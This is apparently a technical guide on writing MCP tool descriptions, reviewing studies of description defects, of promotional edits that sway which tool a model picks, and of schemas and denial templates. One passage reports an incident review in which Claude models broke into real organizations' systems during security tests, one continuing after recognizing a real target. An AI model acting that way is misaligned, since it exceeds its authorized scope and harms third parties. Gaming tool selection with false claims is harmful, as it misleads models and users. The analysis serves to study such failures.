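The same approach works for actions that produce no file. If the assistant sends an email or creates a calendar event, the host can use the service's response to display a confirmation with the recipient or the event's time. TrentTompkins's program had a log that recorded that no command had run, and a host could use such a log to hold back a claim of success that has no matching call. The host should also display tool results only from its own records, so that a fake result in the model's text doesn't look like a real one.

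These checks don't measure how well the model did the task. The host can confirm that `expenses.xlsx` exists and opens, but the button will still work if the model left out half the expenses. Someone has to compare the spreadsheet with the original list to catch the omission.

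## How often tool descriptions are wrong, and what the errors do

A host application can check whether a file exists before it displays a download button, but it has no similar check for a tool's description. Wang and colleagues tried to count how often tool descriptions are wrong on public MCP servers. They also tested how a description affects which tool a model chooses.

### A survey of 10,831 servers

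In March 2025, when the protocol was still new, Wang and colleagues collected servers from GitHub and four online directories. They parsed each server's source code to find where it registers its tools, then paired each description with the code it describes. They used these pairs and older software documentation standards to derive four qualities that a description should have and 18 kinds of defect.

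| Quality | What a good description does | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matches the code | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137), undeclared behavior (931), nonexistent behavior (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behavior (72) |
| Functionality | Explains what the tool is for and when to call it | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing description (3,572), no conditions for use (2,972), confusing conditions for use (1,583) |
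| Completeness | Covers parameters, return values and side effects | Return value not described (3,093), parameter not described (1,285), side effects missing (773), parameter type not described (14) |
| Conciseness | Leaves out what the model doesn't need | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repetition (154) |

The most common defect, which the paper reports in 73% of servers, is a tool name that another server also uses. This has little to do with false descriptions. Two servers can each have a well-described tool called `read_file`, and the shared name causes trouble only if someone connects both to the same application. The 3,449 wrong parameter meanings are more worrying, because they affect about 32% of the collection if each is in a different server.

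Judging by their names, two of the smaller categories match the errors defined in the first section: "nonexistent behavior" is an overstated capability, and "undeclared behavior" is an understated one. By these counts, descriptions understate what a tool does more often than they overstate it, although a description that gives a parameter the wrong meaning could do either.

The survey compares descriptions only with code, so it would miss errors about what the user sees. For example, the third definition of `run_python` told the model to write a link that the interface can't open. The survey probably wouldn't count this as an error, because the code does save the file where the description says it will.

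### How reliable the labels are

A language model, gpt-4o-mini, did most of the labeling. It read each description alongside its code and listed any problems. If a problem was similar enough to an existing category, it went into that category. Otherwise, the model created a new one. The researchers then matched the categories to the documentation standards by hand.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the model's labels. This matters most for the rare defects. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of sound descriptions as describing nonexistent behavior, it would produce about 540 false reports in a collection this size, nearly as many as the 572 it made. The same error rate couldn't produce 3,449 reports of wrong parameter meanings, so that count is more likely to reflect a real problem, even if the exact number is wrong.

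The paper is also unclear about what it counted, referring to servers in some places and "instances", "cases" or "tools" in others. One server can offer dozens of tools, so if the 3,449 are tools, they could come from far fewer than 32% of servers. But the collection also seems to include 2,436 servers that the researchers classed as "invalid" when they sorted them by programming language. If those had no readable descriptions, the true shares would be higher than the published ones.

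The paper concludes that most servers have at least one defect. If we leave out repeated names and assume the counts are of servers, the figures show only that at least about a third do. The next most common defect affects 3,572 servers, and the other defects could all be in those same servers. The collection also leaves out companies' private servers and is now a year and a half old. It is good evidence that faulty descriptions were common in public MCP servers in early 2025, but it can't give a precise rate for then or now.

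### Missed invocation and erroneous selection

Wang and colleagues also use the selection formula to describe the two failures from the first section, missed invocation and erroneous selection. Let $t^*$ be the right tool for a request $q$. In a missed invocation, the model selects no tool ($\hat{t} = \bot$) because the probability of selecting $t^*$, $P(t^* \mid q, \mathcal{M}_{t^*})$, falls below a threshold $\tau$. The threshold is an addition to the formula, which on its own would always pick the best match, however poor. In an erroneous selection, the model picks another tool $t_i$ because $t_i$ has a higher probability than $t^*$.

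Suppose a user wants a dentist's appointment in her calendar. If the calendar tool's only description is "Writes to the event store", the model may not connect the tool with her request (a missed invocation) and may tell her that it can't add appointments (a false denial). Now suppose the calendar tool is described clearly, but a to-do list tool is described as handling "everything on your schedule". The model may choose the to-do list and report that the appointment is saved, and she won't find it in her calendar. This second failure can occur even if the calendar tool's developer described it perfectly, because it also depends on how other people described their tools.

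Benchmarks of models with MCP tools record cases where the model doesn't use a tool it needs and cases where it chooses the wrong one. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) lists a recurring error in which the model answers from memory although the task clearly needs a tool. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) has separate categories for selecting no relevant tool and selecting the wrong one. These categories don't identify the cause of an error, so a poor description is only one possible explanation. *LiveMCP-101* suggests another, that models rely on memory when they have a long context and many tools to choose from.

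### What changes when only the description changes

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the text by having a language model write different descriptions for the same code, across ten kinds of server. For each of the four qualities, they compared a description that had it with one that was weak in it. They wrote 100 requests per server, ranging from "Read file." to requests that gave the file's full path and the reason for reading it, and recorded which version gpt-4o-mini selected.

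| Quality | Selected when done well | Selected when done poorly | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

The eight rates add up to 89.4%, which suggests that all eight versions competed for each request and would explain why each rate looks low. The differences for functionality, accuracy and completeness are too large to be chance. The paper also reports a statistically significant difference for conciseness (p < 0.05), but an ordinary chi-squared test on the published rates, with 1,000 requests for each version, gives a p-value of about 0.26.

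Functionality mattered most for the shortest requests, where it made a difference of 14.2 points. A request such as "Read file" gives a model little to match except the tool's basic purpose. For the most detailed requests, accuracy made a difference of 10.0 points, functionality 9.5 and completeness 8.3. A developer whose users write short messages should therefore start by making the tool's purpose clear.

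The result for accuracy is odd because the model never sees the code, so it can't tell before a call whether a description is accurate. It must have responded to something in the text, perhaps the more precise wording that accurate parameter descriptions tend to have. If so, an equally precise false description would gain just as much. The experiment didn't include one, so it shows that accurate descriptions attracted calls, but not that accuracy was the reason.

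Every version also ran the same code, so a user would have received the same file whichever one the model picked, and the model couldn't make a wrong choice. The paper concludes that defects cause "measurable selection failures", but its own definition of an erroneous selection requires a right tool that the model passed over. The experiment measured which text a model prefers and did not test whether the model then told the user the truth.

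### Competition between real servers

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues collected ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, such as managing files, calendars or databases. They rewrote only one description in each group to meet their standard. Over 1,000 requests, gpt-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

The advantage appeared in every group, from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. It was 78% for the shortest requests and 68% for the most detailed ones, so a detailed request reduces the effect of the description only slightly. The rewritten descriptions were about as long as the originals, so length probably doesn't explain the advantage.

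The 20% baseline is weak because it assumes that the five servers were equally popular before the rewrite, and the paper doesn't give the chosen server's share with its original text. A server that already received 40% of requests would have gained much less than the published figure implies. The order of the tools could also have affected the result, and the paper's description of the set-up doesn't mention varying it. Still, an average of 72% across ten groups would be unlikely if the rewriting had no effect.

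This result is encouraging for developers, since the descriptions that led models to call a tool were supposed to be true, complete and clear. But other qualities in a description can also lead a model to call a tool.

### Edits that promote a tool without changing it

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested promotional edits to tool descriptions. It is an earlier version of *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, which the first section cited for its finding that such edits can shift a model's choice. The researchers took 258 requests from a standard test of function calling, each needing a single tool. For each request, they gave the model two copies of the tool, identical except that one had an edited description, such as one with an extra sentence. They then counted how often the model used each copy correctly.

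The researchers ran every request twice, swapping the order of the two copies of the tool, because order alone had a large effect. When both copies had the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second.

The table shows the ratio of the models' uses of the edited copy to their uses of the original. The last column combines results from ten models on a larger set of requests.

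| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective and urges its use whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Claims that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Adds a usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Names a famous company or person (for the first two columns, "Developed by Google") | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Gives a popularity figure (for the first two columns, 100,000 users) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
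| Combines several edits | over 11 | over 11 | 3.1 |

Of these edits, only the usage example helps a model understand how to use the tool, but it had less effect on GPT-4.1 than a company's name did. The claim to be the most effective tool had the largest effect of any single edit, and it was false in every trial because the other copy was identical. Across the ten models, though, the combined edit led to correct use of the edited copy in 56.3% of cases, compared with 81.8% for the assertive wording alone.

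With the Google sentence added, Qwen2.5-7B used each copy in about 37% of cases, a ratio of 1.0. That is close to what it would do if it always took whichever tool came first, so the ratio doesn't mean that it compared the two descriptions and rated them equal. An operator can therefore change which tool a model uses just by reordering the list.

The edits barely affected how often a model used at least one copy correctly. For GPT-4.1, this rate was 81.0% with identical descriptions and 78.9% with the strongest assertive sentence. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model's preference made little difference because both copies did the same thing. The preference would do harm if the promoted tool were worse, which this experiment didn't test.

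Later work supports the general finding, although none of it is a strict replication. The published version of the study extends the comparison to 17 models. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for studying the security of MCP, ran a related test with deliberately harmful tools and repeated each case ten times. A tool described as the best option succeeded in more than 70% of runs. Success could mean that the model used the tool or that its output served the tool's purpose, so this figure isn't comparable with the ratios in the table.

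### Why competition rewards overstatement

Suppose an assistant has two translation tools that handle only English, French and German. One description lists those three languages. The other reads "The most effective translator for any language. Use whenever possible." If the ratio for GPT-4.1 carried over, the assistant would send the second tool about 88 of every 100 requests for French. It would probably also send that tool nearly all the requests for Finnish, since the first tool's description doesn't list Finnish. The second tool would fail on those requests, and the user would get an error or perhaps an invented translation.

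The author who overstated gains calls in both cases and faces no consequences when the tool fails. The honest author loses French requests that her tool could have handled just as well. The next conversation starts with the same two descriptions, and the model usually has no record that the second tool failed. Unless the host application keeps such a record and acts on it, the model will keep choosing the tool with the false description.

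This pressure has limits. People choose which servers to install and can remove one that keeps failing. If a company's assistant uses only the company's own tools, and each does a different job, the tools don't compete for calls. Wang and colleagues' second experiment also suggests that an honest author can win many calls by writing clearly, at least while rival descriptions are poor. If all five servers in a group had good descriptions, a server might still stand out by using a superlative, but no longer by being clear.

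The survey gives little sign that errors in early 2025 came mainly from authors promoting their tools. It found that descriptions more often left out things a tool did than claimed things it didn't do, and an author who wants more calls has no reason to leave out a capability. Failing to describe return values or conditions for use also looks more like neglect. Wang and colleagues attribute the defects to a habit of writing the code first and the description last. But the incentive to overstate should grow as more servers compete for the same requests.

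### When the code changes and the description doesn't

A tool description can become false when a developer changes the code without updating the description. Some of these changes are easy to notice. For example, if the code starts requiring a parameter that the tool definition doesn't mention, calls fail and the errors appear in a log.

Drift is much harder to notice when the parameters keep their names and types, because every call still passes a schema check even though the tool now does something different. Suppose a developer changes a `send_email` tool so that it saves messages as drafts for approval instead of sending them at once. The model sends the same recipient and text, the tool returns "success", and the model tells the user that the email was sent. Or suppose a search tool starts to leave out archived orders. The model then reports that a customer has placed two orders when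 she has placed nine.

If a developer changes a tool without updating its description, the description understates what the tool can do when she has added an ability and overstates it when she has removed one. A description can also become false without any change to the server's code, if the server passes requests to an outside service and that service changes its rules.

Wang and colleagues' survey can't show how often descriptions go stale after an update. It compares descriptions with code at a single moment, which can reveal that the two disagree but not whether they once agreed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for a study that follows descriptions over time.

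Here is a constructed example from a bank's assistant:

```
name: get_transactions
description: Returns the last 30 days of transactions.
parameters: account_id (string, required): the user's own
  account number
```

This definition was true when the developer wrote it. The code rejected any account number that did not belong to the signed-in user. A year later, the bank's support staff needed the same function for customers' accounts, so a colleague moved the check from the function to the staff application. Nobody added the check to the assistant. The function now returns transactions for any account, but the definition has not changed.

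A user asks what she spent last week but mistypes one digit of her account number. The parameter accepts any string, so the call is valid and the tool returns a stranger's transactions. According to the tool definition, the account number is the user's own, so the model tells her she spent £60 at a garage. The answer is false and the bank has disclosed another customer's data, but the log shows a successful call.

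The server has to enforce the limit by checking each request against the user's login, which would also make the original description true. Changing the description to "Accepts any account number" would make it accurate, and the model might then ask the user to confirm the number, but the tool would still disclose the data if she confirmed the wrong one.

The same outdated phrase could also cause a false denial. Suppose the bank had widened access on purpose so that parents could see their children's accounts. A parent asks about her son's spending, and the model replies that it can look up only her own account. Here the code is right, and the bank needs to change the description.

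### False statements about the environment

Some descriptions cover the model's environment, such as whether it has network access or whether its files will survive the session. An error here can affect how the model interprets the results of every tool. Suppose a prompt states that a sandbox has no internet access when it does. If a user asks for today's exchange rate, the model will probably tell her that it can't look it up. If a command does reach a website, the model has two possible explanations: the prompt is wrong, or the website is an imitation inside the sandbox. A model that trusts the prompt will conclude that the website is an imitation, and may then act as if its actions there have no real consequences.

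Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the tests. This understatement of what the deployment could do led to harmful action rather than refusal. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because of the prompts. It thought that a truthful prompt might have changed their behavior, and that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope.

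After a longer investigation, which also found a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that it had been too confident about what the models believed. It now also blames the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and continued anyway, apparently assuming it had permission, so the false statement about the network can't fully explain that case. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated, but when Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems.

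Anthropic also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered tool results. Hints that the network was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but had no clear effect on what it did. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated one.

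## Writing a tool description as a specification

A tool description can be accurate but incomplete, leaving the model to guess whether the tool sends an email, how long a file lasts or what the user will see. A developer can remove much of this guesswork by writing the description as a specification, in which each sentence makes a claim that someone could check against the deployment.

### What a description should state

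Here is what a specification for a calendar tool might contain. The examples are constructed.

| What to state | Example | What the model may do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Creates an event in the user's own calendar | Overlook the tool |
| When to use it and when not | Use it to schedule something at a set time. For tasks without a time, use `add_todo` | Pick the wrong tool |
| Inputs | `start` is in the user's local time | Book the wrong hour |
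| Output | Returns the event's ID and the saved start time | Report a time it never checked |
| Side effects | Emails an invitation to every guest | Send invitations to people the user only meant to list |
| Limits | Does not create repeating events | Promise a weekly appointment |
| Conditions of availability | Works only if the user's organization allows calendar access | Tell her to try again later when she needs to ask an administrator |
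| How the result reaches the user | The interface shows the event under the reply | Invent a link to the event |

The author of an MCP server can fill in the first six rows from the code. The last two usually depend on the host application, so the host's developer should add them to the description or the system prompt.

### Limits of the tool and limits of the assistant

Anthropic's example of a good tool description, for a stock price tool, ends, "It will not provide any other information about the stock or company." That sentence describes a limit of the tool. If the developer had written "You cannot provide any other information about the company", the model might refuse to name the company's founder, which it could do from memory, or to look up the company's latest results with a search tool.

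The developer of the stock price tool can check the first sentence by reading the code. Checking the second requires knowing about every other tool in the deployment, the user's permissions, the interface and what the model can answer without tools. Only the operator can know most of this, so a sentence beginning "This assistant cannot" belongs in the operator's system prompt, never in a third party's tool description.

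An operator may also want to limit the assistant as a matter of policy. AWS's *Tool calling systems*, a guide to Amazon's Nova models, has a sample system prompt for an insurance assistant that must "ONLY help with retrieving and processing claims for a single user". The operator is entitled to make that rule, but the same prompt also forbids the model to disclose its tools and tells it to answer any question about them with "Sorry I cannot answer." A customer who asks whether the assistant can list her open claims could get that reply even though it was built to list them.

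Some models refuse general questions even when the description limits only the tool. An operator using one of these models may also need the scope instruction that Paturi and colleagues tested.

### Rewriting the run_python definitions

Two of the three `run_python` definitions in the first section were faulty. One read "Runs Python code. For calculations only." The other told the model to give the user a file by writing a `file:///` link, which the interface can't open. Suppose also that code in the sandbox has no internet access and that the host deletes files after 24 hours. This definition could replace the first faulty one:

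```
name: run_python
description: Runs Python code in a sandbox, separate from the
  user's computer, and returns whatever the code prints. Use it
  for calculations, for analyzing data, and for making files
  such as spreadsheets and charts. You do not need it for
  questions you can answer directly. Each file saved to /outputs
  appears to the user as a download button under the reply and
  lasts 24 hours. Code run with this tool has no internet
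  access. Other tools may have it.
parameters: code (string, required): Python source code. Print
  any value you need to read.
```

The second faulty definition needs a smaller repair:

```
name: run_python
description: Runs Python code and returns whatever it prints.
  To give the user a file, save it to /outputs. A download
  button then appears under the reply. Do not write a link to
  the file, because the interface cannot open it.
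parameters: code (string, required)
```

| Old wording | New wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Runs Python code." | "in a sandbox, separate from the user's computer, and returns whatever the code prints" | The model learns that it can't read the user's own files and that it must print a value to see it |
| "For calculations only." | "Use it for calculations, for analyzing data, and for making files" | "Only" could mean a technical limit, a ban or a recommendation |
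| None | "You do not need it for questions you can answer directly" | The model has no reason to force other questions into the tool |
| None | "appears to the user as a download button under the reply and lasts 24 hours" | The model can say where the file is and when it will disappear |
| None | "Code run with this tool has no internet access. Other tools may have it." | The limit applies to the code, so the model can still use a search tool |
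| "write a link in the reply: file:///outputs/&lt;filename&gt;" | "A download button then appears under the reply." | The host delivers the file, and the model only has to mention it |
| None | "Do not write a link to the file, because the interface cannot open it." | A model that learned to write file links in training may do so unless the text rules it out |

If "For calculations only" was meant to ban files, the operator should put that rule in the system prompt: "Do not make files in this product. Offer a table in the reply." The model can then truthfully tell the user that the product doesn't provide files, instead of claiming that it can't make them.

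Both new definitions are accurate for this deployment, but one is more than twice as long as the other. The shorter one covers the request for a spreadsheet, and the longer one would also help a user who returns two days later or asks for a live exchange rate.

### How complete published descriptions are

Most published descriptions leave out much of this. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers that earlier benchmark studies had used. They drew up six criteria from Anthropic's guidance and 15 other sources. Three language models scored every description from 1 to 5 on each criterion. An average below 3 counted as a "smell", which is a software engineers' term for a sign of poor design.

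| Defect | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Limits not stated | 89.8% |
| No clear guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Parameters not explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples missing or unhelpful | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |
| At least one defect | 97.1% |

A missing example is a minor fault, and ignoring it would let only one more tool pass. The strict threshold matters more. An Airbnb search tool scored 3, 2 and 3 for its purpose, and the average of 2.7 put it among the 56%. The paper also gives "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." as an example of a poor description, though most readers could say what that tool is for. The 56% therefore includes many descriptions that lack detail but are still understandable.

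The 23 servers maintained by organizations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft did no better than the 80 from the wider community, so a well-known maintainer is little assurance that a server's tool descriptions are complete.

The three models judged the text without the tool's code, so they could find omissions but not falsehoods. A detailed description of a feature that doesn't exist could score 5. Wang and colleagues' survey, which compared descriptions with code, is better evidence about accuracy.

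### A trial of fuller descriptions

Hasan and colleagues then tested whether fuller descriptions help models complete tasks. They used MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 202 tools and 231 realistic tasks in six areas, such as finance and web search. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the descriptions to cover purpose, guidance on use, limits, parameters and examples. To keep the model from making up examples and limits, the researchers gave it logs from running the relevant tools on requests that should succeed and requests that should fail.

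| Model | Tasks completed, original → fuller | Average steps per task, original → fuller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The median gain across the four models was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. More steps mean more calls to the model, so users wait longer and operators pay more. The gains were uneven. Qwen3-Coder's success rate on finance tasks rose from 40.0% to 72.5%, but the median gain was only 2.57 points across the 23 combinations of model and area that had results for both versions.

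The paper also reports that performance got worse in four of 24 combinations (16.67%). In three of these, judging by the published percentages, the model completed one fewer task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 completed five fewer of the 55 web search tasks, but the researchers had switched to a different search server for that area. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that fuller descriptions make models fail at tasks they could otherwise do.

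The gains have a similar weakness. For three models, the researchers took the "original" results from the benchmark's own publication and ran only the new descriptions, so differences between the two set-ups could account for some of the extra successes and steps. Qwen3-Next was the only model they ran with both versions. It gained 5.6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Its average number of steps fell by about a quarter, but the paper also reports that it needed more steps on 74% of tasks. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the figures for steps are less certain than the figures for success.

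Qwen3-Next also had a smaller context window than the others, so the researchers gave it only each tool's purpose, usage guidance and limits. The study's best-controlled result therefore comes from descriptions that were fuller than the originals but left out two of the five parts.

### Why longer is not always better

To find out which parts mattered, Hasan and colleagues repeated five of the combinations with some parts removed. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

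| Parts included | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Navigation, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| All except examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and guidance on use | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and limits | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
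| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

No selection of parts performed best everywhere. Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference, but 19 to 55 tasks per column may be too few to detect a moderate one. Most of the gaps are small in absolute terms, and the ten-point gap in finance, between 57.5% and 67.5%, is a difference of four tasks.

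With the best shorter version in each column, the models completed 61 of 192 tasks, compared with 57 with the full text. Chance could easily produce that difference, and choosing the best versions after seeing the results inflates their total. But the full text was not clearly ahead, as it should have been if length itself helped.

The content of a description seems to matter more than its length. Part of the finance guidance for a share price tool was to set the end date one day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price, which a model can't work out from the parameter list. The limits section for the same tool contained the warning that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". GPT-4.1-mini had identified a problem in the documentation but included it in the description without resolving it. Hasan and colleagues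 suggest that vague text of this kind is why the full description did worse in finance, which is plausible but based on reading the descriptions after the experiment.

A practical test for each sentence is whether the model would get something wrong without it. The end-date advice passes this test. A sentence that calls the tool powerful and flexible fails, as does a warning that the author could have resolved by running the tool.

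### Where the official guidance differs

Anthropic recommends "extremely detailed descriptions" of at least three or four sentences and calls them "by far the most important factor in tool performance", but it publishes no figures with that claim. OpenAI also asks for clear and detailed descriptions but suggests shortening them if they use too many tokens. AWS asks for definitions that are "clear and concise". Model Context Protocol (2025) gives almost no guidance on writing descriptions. It defines the field as a "human-readable description of functionality" and requires a schema for a tool's inputs but not for its outputs.

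The companies also disagree about where to explain when a model should use a tool. Anthropic recommends the tool description. OpenAI recommends the system prompt, except for deferred tools, whose function descriptions should carry the detailed guidance. Anthropic's approach is safer for third-party tools, because the author of an MCP server can't edit the operator's system prompt. An operator who writes both texts can put the guidance in either one, but should avoid repeating it in both, because someone will eventually update only one of them.

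Anthropic offers a separate field for examples and checks each one against the tool's schema. A simple example uses about 20–50 tokens. OpenAI recommends examples for recurring failures but warns that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models. Hasan and colleagues' results are compatible with both positions, so a developer has to test examples on the model they plan to use.

There is more agreement about separating similar tools. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide advises developers to distinguish tools by when to use them as well as by what they do, and AWS asks for "boundary conditions" between them. Even AWS's improved insurance definitions leave gaps. One describes a tool that returns the identifiers of all open claims. If a customer asks for all the claims she opened in the last week, the identifiers may not show when she opened each one, and the list would omit any she has since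 closed. The description needs a sentence such as "Does not return dates or closed claims."

Neither this guidance nor Hasan and colleagues' criteria call for developers to describe what the user will see. The faulty `run_python` definition with the dead link could comply with all of the guidance.

### What a schema can enforce

Some requirements don't need prose because software can enforce them. A schema can require a number or a certain date format, or restrict a parameter to a list of values. With strict mode or a grammar, the provider applies these restrictions as the model writes, which is called constrained decoding.

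A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the format and shares their probability among the rest. If $x$ is the text so far and $A(x)$ is the set of tokens the format allows next, the new probability of a token $v$ is

$$P'(v \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(v \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in A(x)} P(u \mid x)} & \text{if } v \in A(x) \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

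If a `units` parameter allows only "celsius" and "fahrenheit", the model can't write "kelvin", even if it would otherwise give that value a high probability. It can still choose "fahrenheit" for a user in Paris, where temperatures are normally given in Celsius.

An example in OpenAI's guide shows that a tool's description and grammar can disagree. The grammar for a tool called `timestamp` accepts entries like "August 7th 2025 at 10AM" and requires AM or PM, but the description reads "Saves a timestamp in date + time in 24-hr format." If the description refers to what the model should write, it is wrong, and only the grammar prevents the error. It may be right if it refers to how the tool stores the time, but the model can't determine which is meant. The grammar also accepts "August 99th" because it checks only that the day has one or two digits.

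A badly designed schema can force the model to make up a value. OpenAI's strict mode requires every parameter to be present, so a developer makes one optional by also allowing the value `null`. Suppose a booking tool requires a phone number and the developer forgets to allow `null`. If the model calls the tool for a user who hasn't given her number, it has to write something in that field. An instruction never to guess can at best get the model to ask her for the number before it calls the tool.

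A server should validate every call itself because constrained decoding can't check everything. Since July 2026, a tool's schema may use any keyword in the current JSON Schema standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but OpenAI's strict mode supports only some JSON Schema features, and Anthropic's rejects certain text patterns.

A schema is often most reliable when it leaves the model fewer values to fill in. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in values that the application already knows. In the earlier example of the bank's assistant, `get_transactions` took an account number, and one wrong digit exposed a stranger's spending. If the tool took no account number and the server used the signed-in user's account, a typo couldn't expose someone else's spending, and the description wouldn't need to explain whose number to enter.

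Only prose can explain what a value means, what else a call will change, why the model should choose this tool over another and what the user will see.

### Generating availability statements from settings

Because availability varies between users and over time, a fixed sentence about it will sooner or later be false. The host application already has a record that decides which tools to switch on. It can use the same record to write the sentence:

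```
for capability in capabilities:
    state = settings.state(capability, user)
    if state == "on":
        tools.append(capability.definition)
    notices.append(capability.notice[state])
```

For each capability, a person writes one notice for every possible state. These could be the notices for the calendar:

| State | Definition in the prompt? | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | This assistant can add events to the user's calendar. |
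| Not connected | No | The user has not connected a calendar. She can do so under Settings > Calendar. |
| Off, by the user | No | The user has switched calendar access off. She can switch it on under Settings > Calendar. |
| Off, by an administrator | No | The user's organization has switched calendar access off. An administrator can switch it on. |

The tool list and the notice can't contradict each other, because both depend on `state`. If a developer adds a fifth state and forgets to write its notice, the last line raises an error, which a test can catch before a model gets outdated text. The same method works for numbers. A description that includes "the last 30 days of transactions" can take the 30 from the constant that sets the limit.

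The host has to rebuild the notices for every request, since a user may connect her calendar halfway through a conversation. This can raise costs, because providers charge less for the start of a prompt if it matches an earlier one, and changing the tool list near the start loses that discount. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that listing tools in a consistent order helps for this reason. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting avoids changing the list, but the prompt still contains the definition of a tool the model can't use, so the notice that the tool is off becomes essential. The host can put the notices after the parts of the prompt that stay the same, so that those parts still get the discount.

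Generated text is only as accurate as the setting it is generated from. If the calendar is switched on but the calendar service is down, the notice will still list adding events as something the assistant can do. The host has to report that failure when it happens.

### A template for denial messages

The same record can supply most of a denial message. The host fills in five facts and returns them as the tool result:

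```
Not done: <the action, and whether anything changed>
Blocked: <this call, this tool, or all tools of this kind>
Cause: <who or what blocked it, or "not disclosed">
Until: <a time, an event, or "unknown">
Still possible: <what the user's permissions allow>
```

What to tell the user is an instruction, and models may distrust instructions in tool results, so it goes in the system prompt:

```
If a tool result begins with "Not done", tell the user what did
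not happen, the cause if the result gives one, and what would
change the situation. Do not repeat the call until then, and do
not use another tool to get around the block. Offer what the
result lists as still possible.
```

If an administrator has blocked changes to the calendar, the result might read:

```
Not done: The event "Dentist, 14 May" is not in the calendar.
  Nothing changed.
Blocked: Creating and editing events. Reading still works.
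Cause: The user's organization does not allow changes.
Until: An administrator allows them.
Still possible: Checking whether the user is free on 14 May.
  Writing out the details for her to copy.
```

The "Blocked" line keeps the model from giving up on the calendar altogether.

The host should fill in every line, even if only with "not disclosed" or "unknown". If the cause is missing, the model may assume a likely one, such as a temporary fault. "Not disclosed" makes clear that a cause exists but the model hasn't been given it. If the host can't tell whether anything changed, the first line should read "Outcome unknown", with an instruction to check before trying again.

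### The case for cautious understatement

Some operators prefer to understate what a tool can do. If a feature works most of the time, they may think it safest to tell the model that it doesn't exist. A user who is wrongly told that a feature works can lose hours or believe that a payment went through when it didn't, while a user who is wrongly told that it doesn't exist seems to miss only a convenience.

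A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let $p$ be the probability that the feature works, $B$ the benefit to the user when it does, and $C$ the cost of promising it and failing. Describing the feature is better than denying it if

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If a failed promise does four times as much harm as a success does good, the feature has to work more than 80% of the time for the promise to do more good than harm. A failed spreadsheet export does little harm, so the threshold is low. For a bank transfer, it could be 99% or more.

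But an operator can also lower $C$ by describing the feature along with its weakness: "Export sometimes fails for files over 50 MB. Tell the user that the file is ready only after the result lists it." Any failure then shows up in the tool result before the model has told the user that the file is ready, so the user loses a minute instead of an afternoon. This works whenever the result shows the failure, so understatement makes most sense for failures that the result would hide.

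Operators are also likely to underestimate the harm done when an assistant wrongly says it can't do something. When an assistant promises something it can't do, users complain and the log often contains an error. A user who is wrongly told that the assistant can't make spreadsheets has no reason to report a fault, and the log looks like an ordinary conversation. Operators who adjust descriptions in response to complaints will therefore tend to make them too cautious.

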